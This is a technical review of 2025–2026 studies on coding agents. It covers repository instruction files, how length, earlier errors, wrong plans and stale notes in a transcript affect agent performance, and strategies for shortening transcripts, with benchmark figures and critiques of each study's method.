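Many projects give agents written notes about the repository, usually in a file called `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md` in the main folder. The harness adds this file to the prompt at the start of a session. It may describe the project's layout, its build and test commands, and its coding rules. As of October 2026, 26.3% of 22,854 popular, active repositories had at least one of these files, according to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026).

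*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the files help. It ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, with four models from 2025, on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite and 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known repositories whose developers had written such a file. The study compared each agent's work with no file, with a model-generated file and, on the new tasks only, with the developers' file. The table shows the average change compared with no file.

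| Author of the file | Tasks | Resolve rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | SWE-bench Lite | −0.5 points | +20% |
| Model | New tasks | −2 points | +23% |
| Developers | New tasks | +2.4 points | +19% |

None of the three changes in the resolve rate is statistically significant. The resolve rate was about 4.4 percentage points higher with the developers' files than with the models' files (the paper's "7%" seems to be a relative figure). The p-value was 0.038, but this difference would not be significant after a standard correction for the four comparisons made. The paper also gives 19% as the largest cost increase from developers' files, but its cost table shows that 19% is the average and that GPT-5.2's cost rose by 42%.

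The length of the files explains little of the extra cost. The developers' files averaged 641 words, or roughly 850 tokens, so resending one through a 45-step run adds about 38,000 tokens, most of them cached. Agents given a file also ran more tests and searched and read more. They followed specific instructions in the files too. For example, they used `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise.

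Most of the instruction files described the project's layout, but these descriptions did not help any agent reach a relevant file meaningfully sooner. GPT-5.1 mini took longer, partly because it searched for the instruction file, which was already in its prompt. A model that generates a description from the repository can include only what another agent could find there. Developers can add knowledge that is not in the code, which may explain why the files they wrote worked somewhat better.

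*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found savings instead. With an AGENTS.md file, the average run time fell from 163 to 130 seconds and output tokens fell by 20%. Input tokens fell by about 10% on average but hardly changed in the median run, so a few runs that used many tokens accounted for much of the token saving. The two studies used different tasks and measures. The contents of the file can also affect the result, since a file that stops an agent from doing something slow can save time in one project, while a long list of required checks raises the cost of runs in another.

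*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports one such saving. In opshin, a compiler project, the instruction file warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.4 times per run instead of 3.7, and finished about 23% sooner. The result comes from only a handful of tasks, and Khatri looked for the explanation after seeing the results.

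Khatri found no clear effect of an instruction file on correctness in 288 runs. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 53% of runs without the file and 56% with it, while Codex with GPT-5.5 succeeded in 59% without it and 57% with it. The study had only 17 tasks, and Khatri estimated that it would miss even a 30-point effect 43% of the time. Khatri also read several runs that failed only a few tests and found mostly design or programming mistakes that the file would not have prevented.

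### Notes refined on sample tasks

Notes may help more when their author first tests them on an agent and refines them. *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) compared notes refined this way with a fixed set of notes and with no notes, running all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks four times under each condition. The agent resolved significantly more tasks with the refined notes than under either other condition. Almost half of the tasks come from Django, so the result depends heavily on one well-known project.

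*What Happens When the Model Eats the Stack?* (Patel, Jha and colleagues, 2026) reports a large gain from prepared notes in a related kind of work, answering questions from databases. GPT-5.6 Sol studied 12 sample questions and the databases, then wrote notes for later runs. Notes written to improve accuracy were only 2.5 kilobytes long, cost about $1 to produce and raised accuracy on other questions by 19 points. Database questions often depend on facts that even a good programmer can't work out from general knowledge, such as which table holds the official figures.

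Longer notes about the structure of the databases did worse. They took up 162 kilobytes and cost almost $10. Agents that used them spent less time exploring, but their accuracy fell slightly. Patel and colleagues suggest that the agents may have relied too much on the notes. Relying too much on notes is also a problem in a repository when the notes aren't updated to match code changes. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that agents may follow an outdated file over the code.

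## How earlier text in the transcript affects what the agent writes next

An outdated note can mislead an agent because the model generates each step from everything in the transcript, whether or not it is true. A long transcript could make the next step worse because of its length, the position of the relevant fact, or mistakes in earlier steps. These problems occur together in real runs, since a run that is going badly tends to be long and full of errors. Separating their effects requires experiments that change one and keep the others fixed, and most of these use small artificial tasks.

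### Length and position

Early research on long prompts mostly tested whether a model could find a fact in them. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) cites two findings from that work. One, known as "lost in the middle", is that models use a fact less reliably when it is near the middle of a long text than when it is near the beginning or end. The other, which the benchmark NoLiMa tests, is that models have more trouble with a passage that shares few words with the question. An agent could have this problem when an issue and the code use different words for the same thing.

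Du and colleagues tested whether longer input lowers a model's accuracy even when the model can find everything it needs. They took problems that models usually solve in short form, split each into the facts and the question, and inserted up to about 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays between them. One of their four problem sets was HumanEval, in which the model writes a short Python function from a description. In separate runs, they asked the model to copy the facts and the question word for word. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B copied 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy at answering them fell by 24.2%.

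Essays might distract a model, so one experiment replaced them with blank spaces. Accuracy still fell. Another version put the spaces before the facts, which kept the facts right next to the question. This is the cleanest test of length, because the added text has no content and the distance between the facts and the question stays the same. With 30,000 spaces, accuracy fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral 7B.

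The last version of the experiment masked the filler between the facts and the question so that the model could not attend to it. The only remaining difference from the short problem was the distance between the facts and the question. Llama's HumanEval score fell from 57.3% to 7.3%, a loss of 50 points, compared with 19.4 points when the filler was visible spaces. If the filler itself had caused the loss, masking it should have helped. A gap of 30,000 masked positions is probably unlike anything in the model's training, so this result may reflect how these models encode position more than how they handle long transcripts.

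The copying test also proves less than the paper's title suggests, because a model that can copy the facts when told to may still fail to go back to them when solving the problem. But one of the paper's examples points to a loss that failed retrieval doesn't explain. After 25,000 spaces, a model restated that x1 was 100 and x2 equalled x1, concluded that x2 was also 100, and then wrote that it did not have the value of x2.

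Larger models' scores fell less. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o solved about five fewer of HumanEval's 164 problems and Gemini 2.0 about three fewer. Gemini solved 18 fewer with only 7,500 spaces, so the damage did not grow steadily with length. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results show that length alone can hurt performance, but not how much it hurts a model from late 2026. The test inputs were also much shorter than a typical Copilot transcript, and blank spaces are a poor substitute for the related code that fills one.

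Du and colleagues also tried a remedy in which the model first copied out the relevant facts, then answered in a fresh prompt that contained only those facts and the question. At about 26,000 tokens, this raised Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. The remedy works only if the model copies the right facts, which is harder in a repository than in a problem whose facts are all in one block.

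### Earlier mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) studied how the content of earlier steps affects later ones, using a task unrelated to code. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns many five-letter words whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. If `drive` is worth 14 and `alone` is worth −6, the first two answers should be 14 and 8. The task requires no planning and no knowledge from outside the prompt.

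Almost all the models got the first turn right. Yet within 15 turns, even the best of the first group they tested, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts. If a model had the same chance p of being right on every turn, it would get through t turns without a mistake with probability p^t, and half of its attempts would still be flawless after

t = ln 0.5 / ln p

turns. For p = 0.99 this is 69 turns. To reach only 15, p would have to be about 0.955, which is well below the model's accuracy on the first turn. So its accuracy must have fallen as the task went on, and the team's turn-by-turn measurements confirm this.

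The fall in accuracy could come from the growing length of the transcript or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues kept the length fixed by always measuring accuracy at turn 100, and varied the share of mistakes by replacing the model's earlier answers with made-up ones. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. For example, if the history gives 45 where the true total is 40, and the next word is worth 7, the correct answer is 52.

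With no wrong answers in the history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start because of the length alone. The largest models tested this way (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were close to perfect, so length had little effect on them on this task. But when a larger share of the answers in the history were wrong, accuracy at turn 100 fell, even for the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning.

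They suggest that the effect follows from how models learn. Training rewards a model for continuing a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a list of wrong sums is another wrong sum. The same tendency lets a model pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. This limits what the experiment shows about agents, because a history of mostly wrong answers gives the model dozens of examples of incorrect addition, and few real transcripts are like that. The results for histories with a small share of wrong answers are closer to a real run.

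Earlier errors had almost no effect on Qwen3 models that reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer was wrong. The team offers two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to reach a correct answer rather than to continue a pattern, and the harness deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so each turn started fresh. The team also found that the models' reasoning never referred back to their earlier answers. This is hard to reconcile with the scoring, so it is less certain why reasoning helps than that it helps. Each turn supplies only one new word, so a model that ignored the previous total would have to add up the whole list again, and after a wrong total the true sum would count as a mistake.

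Telling models to check their previous total before continuing helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the checks were so long that the models filled their context windows sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

Unlike an agent, a model in this experiment never gets a test result that contradicts it. Sinha and colleagues looked for the same pattern in failed runs from three agent benchmarks, and estimate that it occurred in 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). They identified these cases from notes saying that the agent had repeated its mistakes. But an agent can also repeat a mistake because it lacks the skill to avoid it, as with the repeated actions in failed coding runs. The experiment with planted errors is therefore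 much better evidence than these percentages that earlier mistakes lead to later ones.

### Poison Valleys: a wrong idea in the explanation or in the plan

In the recorded Terminal-Bench runs, unchecked assumptions were the most common trigger of failure, but a finished run can't show what would have happened without them. *Poison Valleys* (Skarich, 2026) deliberately planted wrong ideas in two repair tasks based on real Python packages. PersistQueue stores a queue of records in a database on disk, and Skarich added a faulty function for claiming several records at once. NetworkX analyses networks, and Skarich added a faulty option to its shortest-path search, Dijkstra's algorithm, that lets a user forbid certain connections depending on where a route began.

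Each prompt contained a bug report, an explanation of the fault and a plan for repairing it. The model had to return the repaired source files in a single answer, without using tools or running tests. Skarich prepared 11 wrong ideas about the queue and 8 about the path search, and wrote each as both an explanation and a plan.

One of the ideas about the queue concerns a claim that fails halfway. If a program tries to claim three records and the database reports an error on the third, none of the three should end up claimed. A correct repair puts all the changes into one transaction, which the database saves either completely or not at all. According to the planted explanation, marking the claimed records as ready again is just as good. Under the matching plan, the model keeps a list of the claimed records and, after an error, sets each one back to ready.

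The final state looks the same either way, but with the planted plan, the database saves the first two claims before undoing them. A second program using the same queue could check it before they are undone, find the two records taken and act on that. Of the 25 answers that Skarich collected with this wrong plan, 23 had the fault that the plan's mistake would cause. They failed the checks on whether other programs can see or disturb an unfinished claim, and passed the rest.

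The main comparison is between prompts with a wrong explanation and a correct plan, and prompts with a correct explanation and a wrong plan.

| Task | Failures, wrong explanation only | Failures, wrong plan only | Matched difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersistQueue | 59 of 270 (21.9%) | 145 of 265 (54.7%) | 32.2 points |
| Dijkstra | 101 of 189 (53.4%) | 156 of 188 (83.0%) | 28.9 points |

The two groups did not contain quite the same mix of wrong ideas and models. Skarich therefore used only combinations that occurred in both, and gave each the same weight in both groups:

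difference = Σ w_g × (failure rate with wrong plan in g − failure rate with wrong explanation in g)

Here g is one combination of idea, model and amount of background information in the prompt, and w_g is its weight. The 95% intervals run from 27.0 to 38.8 points for PersistQueue and from 21.1 to 38.6 for Dijkstra. When the plan was already wrong, adding the matching wrong explanation raised the failure rate by only 6.3 and 2.2 points, and the 2.2-point increase could easily be due to chance.

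A wrong explanation may do more harm than this experiment suggests, because the model given one also had a correct plan to copy. When the two disagreed, the code followed the plan, which is not surprising because the plan describes the code. In a real run, the agent writes its own plan, and if it has misunderstood the bug, its plan will usually be wrong too. Comparing wrong and correct explanations while letting the model write the plan would measure the harm better. The experiment also included prompts with no planted error, but they yielded only 45 usable answers across both tasks, too few for a firm baseline.

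The effect varied a lot between models, from slightly negative to 45.1 points for PersistQueue and from 6.6 to 39.1 points for Dijkstra. Some of this variation reflects task difficulty. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed to repair PersistQueue in 99% of its answers, whatever the prompt contained, so a wrong plan could hardly make it worse. The difference stayed large when Skarich left out any one model or any one idea.

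Of the 1,844 requests, 211 produced no usable code, many of them because the account had run out of credit. This had little effect on the main comparison, which lost 31 PersistQueue requests and no Dijkstra requests. The greater limitation is that the experiment used only two tasks, both designed so that an obvious repair breaks something elsewhere. The experimenter, not the model, also supplied the wrong ideas. An agent with tools might have opened a second connection to the queue and noticed the problem, though it would have needed a reason to try.

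### Wrong diagnoses

Users and reviewers also tell agents what they think is wrong. In *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026) gave five models 538 short Python programs, each with a bug and a reviewer's diagnosis. Correct diagnoses described the fault and the change it needed, while wrong ones confidently placed the fault in another part of the program and included an instruction to change that part instead. The pass rates below are calculated from the paper's counts of the programs each model repaired.

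| Model | Correct diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 96.3% | 85.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.1% | 60.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 90.0% | 65.6% |
| GLM-5 | 86.6% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 73.8% | 58.2% |

In one program, which traces a path around a grid, the code called a method `to_back`, but the programmer had misspelled the name as `to_backt` in its definition. Given the wrong diagnosis, that the method's fault was turning right, Qwen3-Coder rewrote part of the method and left the misspelling alone, and the program passed five of its 99 tests. Given the correct diagnosis, the model fixed the name, but the program still passed only 30 tests.

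The gap between the columns includes both the harm of a wrong diagnosis and the loss of a helpful one. Jaiswal and colleagues also ran the models without any diagnosis, which can separate the two effects. They write that a wrong diagnosis was worse than none, but in a chart caption they limit this to the three open-weight models (Kimi, GLM and Qwen). For GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude, much of the gap may come from the loss of a helpful diagnosis.

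The paper claims that models recognize a wrong diagnosis and follow it anyway. In a separate prompt, the team showed each model the same program and diagnosis and asked whether the diagnosis identified the real cause. The models mostly answered that it did not. But the team asked this only about wrong diagnoses, so a model that rejected every diagnosis would have scored perfectly. The two prompts also set different tasks, since judging a diagnosis calls for checking it and following an order to change a particular line does not. A harness could easily request the judgement first, though the experiment doesn't test whether that would lead to better repairs.

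Jaiswal and colleagues also conclude that more reasoning doesn't help. This seems to conflict with the results on the running total, but they capped each answer at 5,000 tokens, and at higher reasoning settings most models reached the cap before writing any code. The cap also affects their conclusion that some programs are irrecoverable. They gave the models up to five more rounds of wrong diagnoses, then up to five rounds to repair the damage on their own, and counted a program as irrecoverable if it still failed or if the answer reached the cap. Only programs that a model had already failed to fix several times reached this last stage, so they were probably harder than average from the start.

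### Misleading comments

A repository also contains statements about its own code, and some of them are false. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) inserted false comments into short Python programs and asked 17 models to predict what each program would return. Comments don't affect how a program runs, so a model that followed only the code would have been just as accurate with them. Instead, accuracy fell by an average of 13.5 percentage points. It fell by 13.3 points when the false statements were written as messages for the program to print.

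Plausible hints that pointed to a wrong result also lowered scores, by an average of 11.1 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell 32.1 points on the programs written by people, compared with about 7 for ordinary false comments. The models had to answer immediately in these tests. Working through the program step by step made them less vulnerable but not immune. Models trained to reason were more robust still, although they used two to three times as many tokens resolving the contradictions. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, and none could run the program, which would have shown the correct result.

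Accurate comments can also mislead a model if the code they describe is wrong. In *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026), comments generally helped models fix bugs. However, comments generated from the buggy code did not help, and sometimes misled the models by presenting the faulty behaviour as intended.

An agent runs the same risk when it summarizes a function before fixing it. In the Requests bug, an agent might read `merge_setting` and write that the function removes any header the request sets to `None`. This summary is accurate, but it makes the bug look like a design decision, and it stays in the transcript while the agent decides what to change.

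### Outdated instruction files

The harness presents instruction files such as `AGENTS.md` to the model as instructions, which it does not do with comments. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* tests whether agents follow the instruction file or the existing code when the two disagree. In each of 40 small Python projects, the file specifies one convention and all the existing code follows another. For instance, the file may specify printing messages while the code writes them to a log. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol each added a feature to every project.

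The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in its closing message in 79 of 80 runs, and nearly always followed the file. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

The paper's explanation is that models learn to rank instructions above tool output. This ranking protects them from prompt injection, in which someone hides commands in a web page or file to take control of an agent. The instruction file reaches the model as part of a user message, while the code arrives as tool output, so it ranks lower. After a sentence was added to the user's own instruction file saying that existing code takes precedence, the agents followed the code in 91.4% of their choices and all the tests passed.

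That reversal is useful in practice but only weakly supports the explanation, since an agent that obeys instructions for any reason would also obey the new instruction. It does show that the agents had taken in the code and could follow it. It is debatable whether they were wrong to follow the file, because from inside the project an outdated rule looks just like a new rule that the team has not applied yet.

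*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an earlier experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues that included a condition without a written rule. Agents chose the better of two implementations every time when a rule recommended it, 33% of the time without a rule, and never when a rule recommended the worse one.

Mehtiyev and colleagues studied outdated facts, which an agent can check. They found three real projects whose instruction files named a folder or file that had since moved. They planted bugs in the code and had Claude Code fix them with the outdated line left in place, corrected or removed. The 732 runs used Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

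| Outdated line | Runs that used the old path | Bugs fixed with outdated line | Bugs fixed with corrected line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command for running tests | 78 of 80 | 79 of 80 | 79 of 80 |
| Steps for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 79 of 80 | 77 of 80 |
| Location of a file | 0 of 84 | 84 of 84 | 84 of 84 |

The agents used an outdated line only when their task called for the information in it. Every fix in the first project ended with a test, so nearly every run used the old test command. No bug in the third project required the file that had moved, and no run looked for it at its old location.

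The old test command failed in a way that was easy to miss. The agents typically ran it in this form, to keep the output short:

```
pytest tests/ifds | tail
```

The folder `tests/ifds` no longer existed, so `pytest` printed an error and ran no tests. The harness still recorded a success, because a shell normally reports the success or failure of the last program in a pipeline, and `tail` had successfully printed the end of the error message. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, the first check of the fix ran no tests.

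Sonnet averaged 7.8 tool calls with the outdated command and 5.8 with the corrected one. It also averaged 7.8 when the line was missing, because it had to work out how to run the tests. Haiku used slightly fewer calls with the outdated command than with the corrected one, but its runs varied too much to draw a conclusion from the difference.

These errors did far less damage than the wrong plans in Poison Valleys, probably because they were easier for the agents to notice. An agent that tries to use a missing folder sees the mistake in the output, but a wrong idea about database transactions produces no such message. In 130 of the 133 runs that used an old path, the agent found the right one, typically within two more calls. However, agents mentioned the outdated line in the closing message in only 21 of the 133 runs, and none corrected the file, so the next agent to work on the project would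 start with the same wrong line in its transcript.

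## What is gained and lost when the transcript is shortened

Old text in the transcript adds to the cost of every later step, takes up room in the context window and can mislead the model. A harness can remove some of it during a run, but it has to choose what to remove before anyone knows what the agent will need.

Most of the transcript is tool output. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025), a study from the software company JetBrains, found that tool outputs made up about 84% of the tokens in an average SWE-agent step. *SWE-Pruner* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) attributed 76% of the tokens in mini-SWE-agent's runs to reading and searching, 12% to running programs and 12% to editing.

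### Four ways to shorten a transcript

The simplest method is to delete old tool outputs and leave everything else. In Lindenbauer and colleagues' version, the harness keeps the last ten outputs and replaces each older one with a placeholder such as "Previous 8 lines omitted for brevity." In the Requests example, the agent could still see that it had printed lines 30 to 70 of `sessions.py` and what it had concluded from them, but not the lines themselves. The transcript still grows, but more slowly, as reasoning, commands and placeholders accumulate.

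A harness can also save each deleted output to a file and give the model a tool for fetching it. This makes deletion reversible, as long as the model calls the tool when it needs the missing text.

Summarizing replaces whole steps, including the reasoning. After 31 steps, the JetBrains harness has a model condense the oldest 21, together with any previous summary, and keeps the last ten unchanged. It repeats this every 21 steps. This keeps the transcript from growing without limit, but a detail from the start of the run has to survive every later summary. If each summary had a 90% chance of keeping a given detail, the detail would survive five summaries only 59% of the time.

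The fourth method is to give the search to a subagent, which reads files in its own transcript and returns only its findings. Suppose a search takes in 30,000 tokens of code and the main agent has 50 steps left. If the main agent did the search itself, the harness would resend that code with each step, for a total of 1.5 million tokens. A 500-token answer resent 50 times adds only 25,000. But the subagent's steps also cost money, and the main agent usually has to open the important lines again before it can edit them.

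Deleting and summarizing both interfere with prompt caching, which works only up to the first token that differs from the earlier request. When the harness keeps only the ten most recent outputs, each new step replaces one more output with a placeholder, so the provider must reprocess roughly the last ten steps each time. Summarizing changes almost the whole prompt, but only once every 21 steps.

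### Two thresholds

In September 2026, Fan and colleagues compared the first three methods in a harness they built from scratch. They ran Mistral-Medium-3.5 and three sizes of Nemotron-3 (30, 120 and 550 billion parameters) on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified and the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1.

For each of eight pairs of model and benchmark, the study tested five strategies: no shortening, deletion, deletion with recall, summaries, and all three methods combined. It tested each strategy with context windows of 32,000, 64,000, 96,000 and 128,000 tokens, which makes 20 settings. Two more settings tested the agent, one without a planning tool and the other with only a shell. That makes 22 settings per pair, or 176 in total.

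The combined strategy has two thresholds, at 60% and 85% of the usable window. If all of a 128,000-token window is usable, they are at 76,800 and 108,800 tokens. If the harness sets aside room for the longest output it allows (16,384 tokens), they are at about 67,000 and 95,000. After every step, the harness does the following:

1. It adds the new reasoning, tool call and output to the transcript. If the model has asked for a stored output, the harness puts that back too.
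2. It protects the opening instructions and the most recent steps, which may fill up to 30% of the window (38,400 tokens) and always include at least two steps. Only the middle can shrink.
3. If the transcript has reached the lower threshold, the harness saves each bulky tool output in the middle to a file and leaves a short stub in its place.
4. If the transcript is still at or above the upper threshold, the harness calls the same model without tools to fold the oldest part of the middle into a running summary.

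Suppose the transcript reaches 80,000 tokens: 4,000 of instructions, 38,400 of recent steps and 37,600 in the middle. Replacing 30,000 tokens of bulky outputs in the middle with 1,000 tokens of stubs cuts the transcript to 51,000 tokens, and the run continues without a summary. The harness would need a summary only when the reasoning, commands and stubs in the middle reached about 66,000 tokens, or about 14,000 with a 32,000-token window.

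### What shortening gained

The table shows success rates averaged over the four models. The column for shortened transcripts also averages over the four strategies that shorten.

| Window (tokens) | SWE-bench Verified, full transcript | SWE-bench Verified, shortened | Gain (points) | Gain on Terminal-Bench (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 10.0% | 45.6% | 35.7 | 9.5 |
| 64,000 | 34.3% | 50.2% | 15.9 | 7.5 |
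| 96,000 | 45.2% | 50.7% | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| 128,000 | 48.1% | 50.8% | 2.7 | 2.8 |

Without shortening, a run ended with an error as soon as its transcript outgrew the context window. On SWE-bench Verified, this happened in 78.7% of runs with a 32,000-token window and 8.7% with a 128,000-token window. It never happened with shortening. At 32,000 tokens, most of the runs without shortening ended while the agent was still looking for the relevant code.

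Overflow alone could account for the whole gain. If the 78.7% of runs that overflowed had succeeded at the average rate for shortened transcripts, the success rate would have risen by

0.787 × 45.6 = 35.9 points,

which is almost exactly the observed gain. The same calculation for 128,000 tokens gives 4.4 points, more than the observed 2.7, perhaps because runs that outgrow a large window tend to be on harder tasks. There is no sign here that the models also reasoned better. With shortening, success was about the same at 64,000 tokens as at 128,000, although a benefit from shorter text could have cancelled out the harm from losing more of it.

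Fan and colleagues found that no shortening strategy consistently had the highest success rate. At 32,000 tokens, for instance, the largest Nemotron resolved 58.4% of SWE-bench issues with summaries alone and 51.4% with deletion alone, while the mid-sized one did slightly better with deletion. The combined strategy was the cheapest of the four on average, because early deletion often made a summary unnecessary. But the study lists a single price for input tokens, with no discount for cached ones, so prompt caching could change the cost ranking.

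Models rarely asked for stored outputs. In 36 of the 64 settings that offered recall, no model used it. Models averaged 0.54 recall calls per task at 32,000 tokens and 0.007 at 128,000, and the smallest model made most of the calls. Adding recall to deletion raised the success rate in 15 comparisons, lowered it in 14 and left it unchanged in three.

In a repository, an agent can usually recover a deleted output by rerunning the command, which also returns the current version of the file. Recall should be more useful for output the agent can't recreate, such as a test log from before an edit, but the study didn't test this separately.

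Each setting ran only once per task, and none of the four models is among the strongest of 2026. The context windows are also small by current standards. Many of Anthropic's recent models accept a million tokens, so developers should shorten their transcripts much more often to save money than to prevent overflow.

### Planning and shell-only tools

The planning tool lets the model write and update a task plan. The harness adds the latest version to every prompt instead of storing it in the transcript, so no deletion or summary can remove it. The table shows how success and cost per task on SWE-bench Verified changed without this tool, and when the shell replaced the dedicated tools for files, searches and web pages. All these runs used the combined strategy and a 128,000-token window.

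| Model | Standard harness | No planning tool | Shell only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% ($0.09) | 13.6% ($0.02) | 10.2% ($0.03) |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% ($0.34) | 46.6% ($0.25) | 42.4% ($0.35) |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% ($2.33) | 67.8% ($3.31) | 69.4% ($1.11) |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% ($3.14) | 69.0% ($4.65) | 45.4% ($1.72) |

Planning kept the weakest model, Nemotron-3 30B, from stopping early. Without a plan, its median run lasted five steps instead of 40, and 69% of its runs ended without an edit, compared with 28% with a plan. For the two strongest models, planning mainly saved money. It cut the median run of Nemotron-3 550B from 108 steps to 74, mostly by reducing the checks after an edit, which Fan and colleagues call redundant. Success fell by two points, which could be due to chance.

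The smallest Nemotron did badly with only a shell because it kept calling tools that had been removed, which ended 66% of its shell-only runs on Terminal-Bench. The largest combined several operations into one command and resolved more issues at less than half the cost. Familiarity with the shell seems to matter as well as general ability. Mistral matched the largest Nemotron in the standard harness but lost 23 points on SWE-bench Verified with only a shell, and a third of those runs ended without an edit. On Terminal-Bench, where it already used the shell for most of its work, it gained almost seven points.

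The shell-only setting also removed the automatic check for errors after each edit and the rule that the agent must read a file before editing it. The experiment compares two complete sets of tools, so it doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

### Deletion compared with summaries

Du and colleagues' experiments with blank text suggest that a shorter transcript would help a model reason, but Lindenbauer and colleagues found little sign of this in SWE-agent. They ran five model set-ups on SWE-bench Verified, with context windows of 122,000 to a million tokens. The table gives the resolve rate and the cost per issue.

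| Model | Full transcript | Deletion | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% ($1.12) | 15.0% ($0.55) | 16.0% ($0.50) |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 23.0% ($0.51) | 24.6% ($0.46) | 24.8% ($0.51) |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% ($1.29) | 54.8% ($0.61) | 53.8% ($0.64) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% ($0.41) | 35.6% ($0.18) | 36.0% ($0.24) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 40.4% ($0.56) | 36.4% ($0.24) | 31.4% ($0.25) |

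Both methods roughly halved the cost in four of the five set-ups. The paper concludes that neither significantly reduced the resolve rate, but its table marks both drops for Gemini with reasoning as significant. Summaries lowered that model's rate by nine points. None of the increases in resolve rate was significant.

Runs with summaries also tended to be longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 52 steps with summaries, 50 with the full transcript and 44 with deletion. The team suggests that a summary obscures signs of failure that would otherwise have made the agent stop. The runs may also be longer because the agent repeats work whose details the summary left out. For Qwen3-32B without reasoning, deletion lengthened the runs instead.

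The right number of outputs to keep depends on the harness. When the team moved the ten-output rule from SWE-agent to OpenHands, performance fell sharply and recovered only when the harness kept the last 58 outputs. The team's explanation is that OpenHands keeps failed attempts in the transcript while SWE-agent removes them, so ten steps of OpenHands contain less useful information.

Lindenbauer and colleagues also tried deleting outputs first and summarizing only after a longer wait, much like the two-threshold strategy. On 50 issues, this cost 7% less than deleting alone and 11% less than summarizing alone. With poorly chosen settings, the combination increased the cost, partly because it disrupted caching.

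### Filtering files before the agent reads them

Wang and colleagues' SWE-Pruner shortens tool output before it enters the transcript. When the agent runs `cat` or `grep`, it can add a question such as "How is authentication handled?" A small model with 0.6 billion parameters then scores every token of the output for relevance to the question. The score of a line is the average over its tokens,

line score = (sum of its token scores) / (number of tokens in the line),

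and the harness returns only the lines that score above a threshold. If the agent leaves out the question, it gets the full output.

On SWE-bench Verified, mini-SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 360 of 500 issues with the filter and 353 without it, and used 23% fewer tokens with the filter. With GLM-4.6, it resolved 283 issues instead of 277 and used 38% fewer tokens. Gains of six or seven issues could easily be chance, so the reduction in tokens is much better established than the increase in issues resolved.

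In a smaller comparison, the agent resolved 31 of 50 issues with full outputs, 32 with SWE-Pruner, 28 with summaries by a language model and 27 with a method that drops individual tokens. Dropping tokens can break the code's syntax, and a summary can leave out the exact text an edit depends on. For the Requests bug, a summary might mention that the headers are in a `CaseInsensitiveDict` but not that its constructor accepts a list of pairs. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the lower result for summaries is consistent with Sam-Bodden's finding that few questions about how a class behaves could be answered from summaries.

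A filter can also hide the line that explains a bug, because the agent writes its question before it has seen the code. When answering questions about three repositories, GLM-4.6 took 29–41% more steps with the filter because it opened more files before answering. It still used fewer tokens overall, and its average score was unchanged on one repository and slightly lower on the other two.

### Keeping file contents up to date

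Shortening can also remove text that is wrong because the file has since changed. *ProcCtrlBench* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "ghost context" for redundant, outdated or already summarized text that stays in the transcript for a long time and is rarely useful. Its detector flagged ghost context in 61% of 200 hand-labelled runs, more often than any of the ten other defects it checked for.

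Ghost context was associated with failure, but less strongly than "context window thrashing", in which an agent loads a lot of text, compresses it and soon has to find the same facts again. These are only correlations, and either problem has more time to develop in long runs on hard tasks.

*CORVUS* (Zheng, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when stale copies of files can't build up. In an ordinary harness, 834 of Claude Sonnet 4's 3,207 file reads (26%) were of files it had already read, and each repeat added another copy to the transcript. CORVUS instead keeps a list of the files the agent has opened. The transcript records only that the agent opened a file, and before every step the harness places the current contents of all the listed files at the end of the prompt, so each file appears once, in its latest version.

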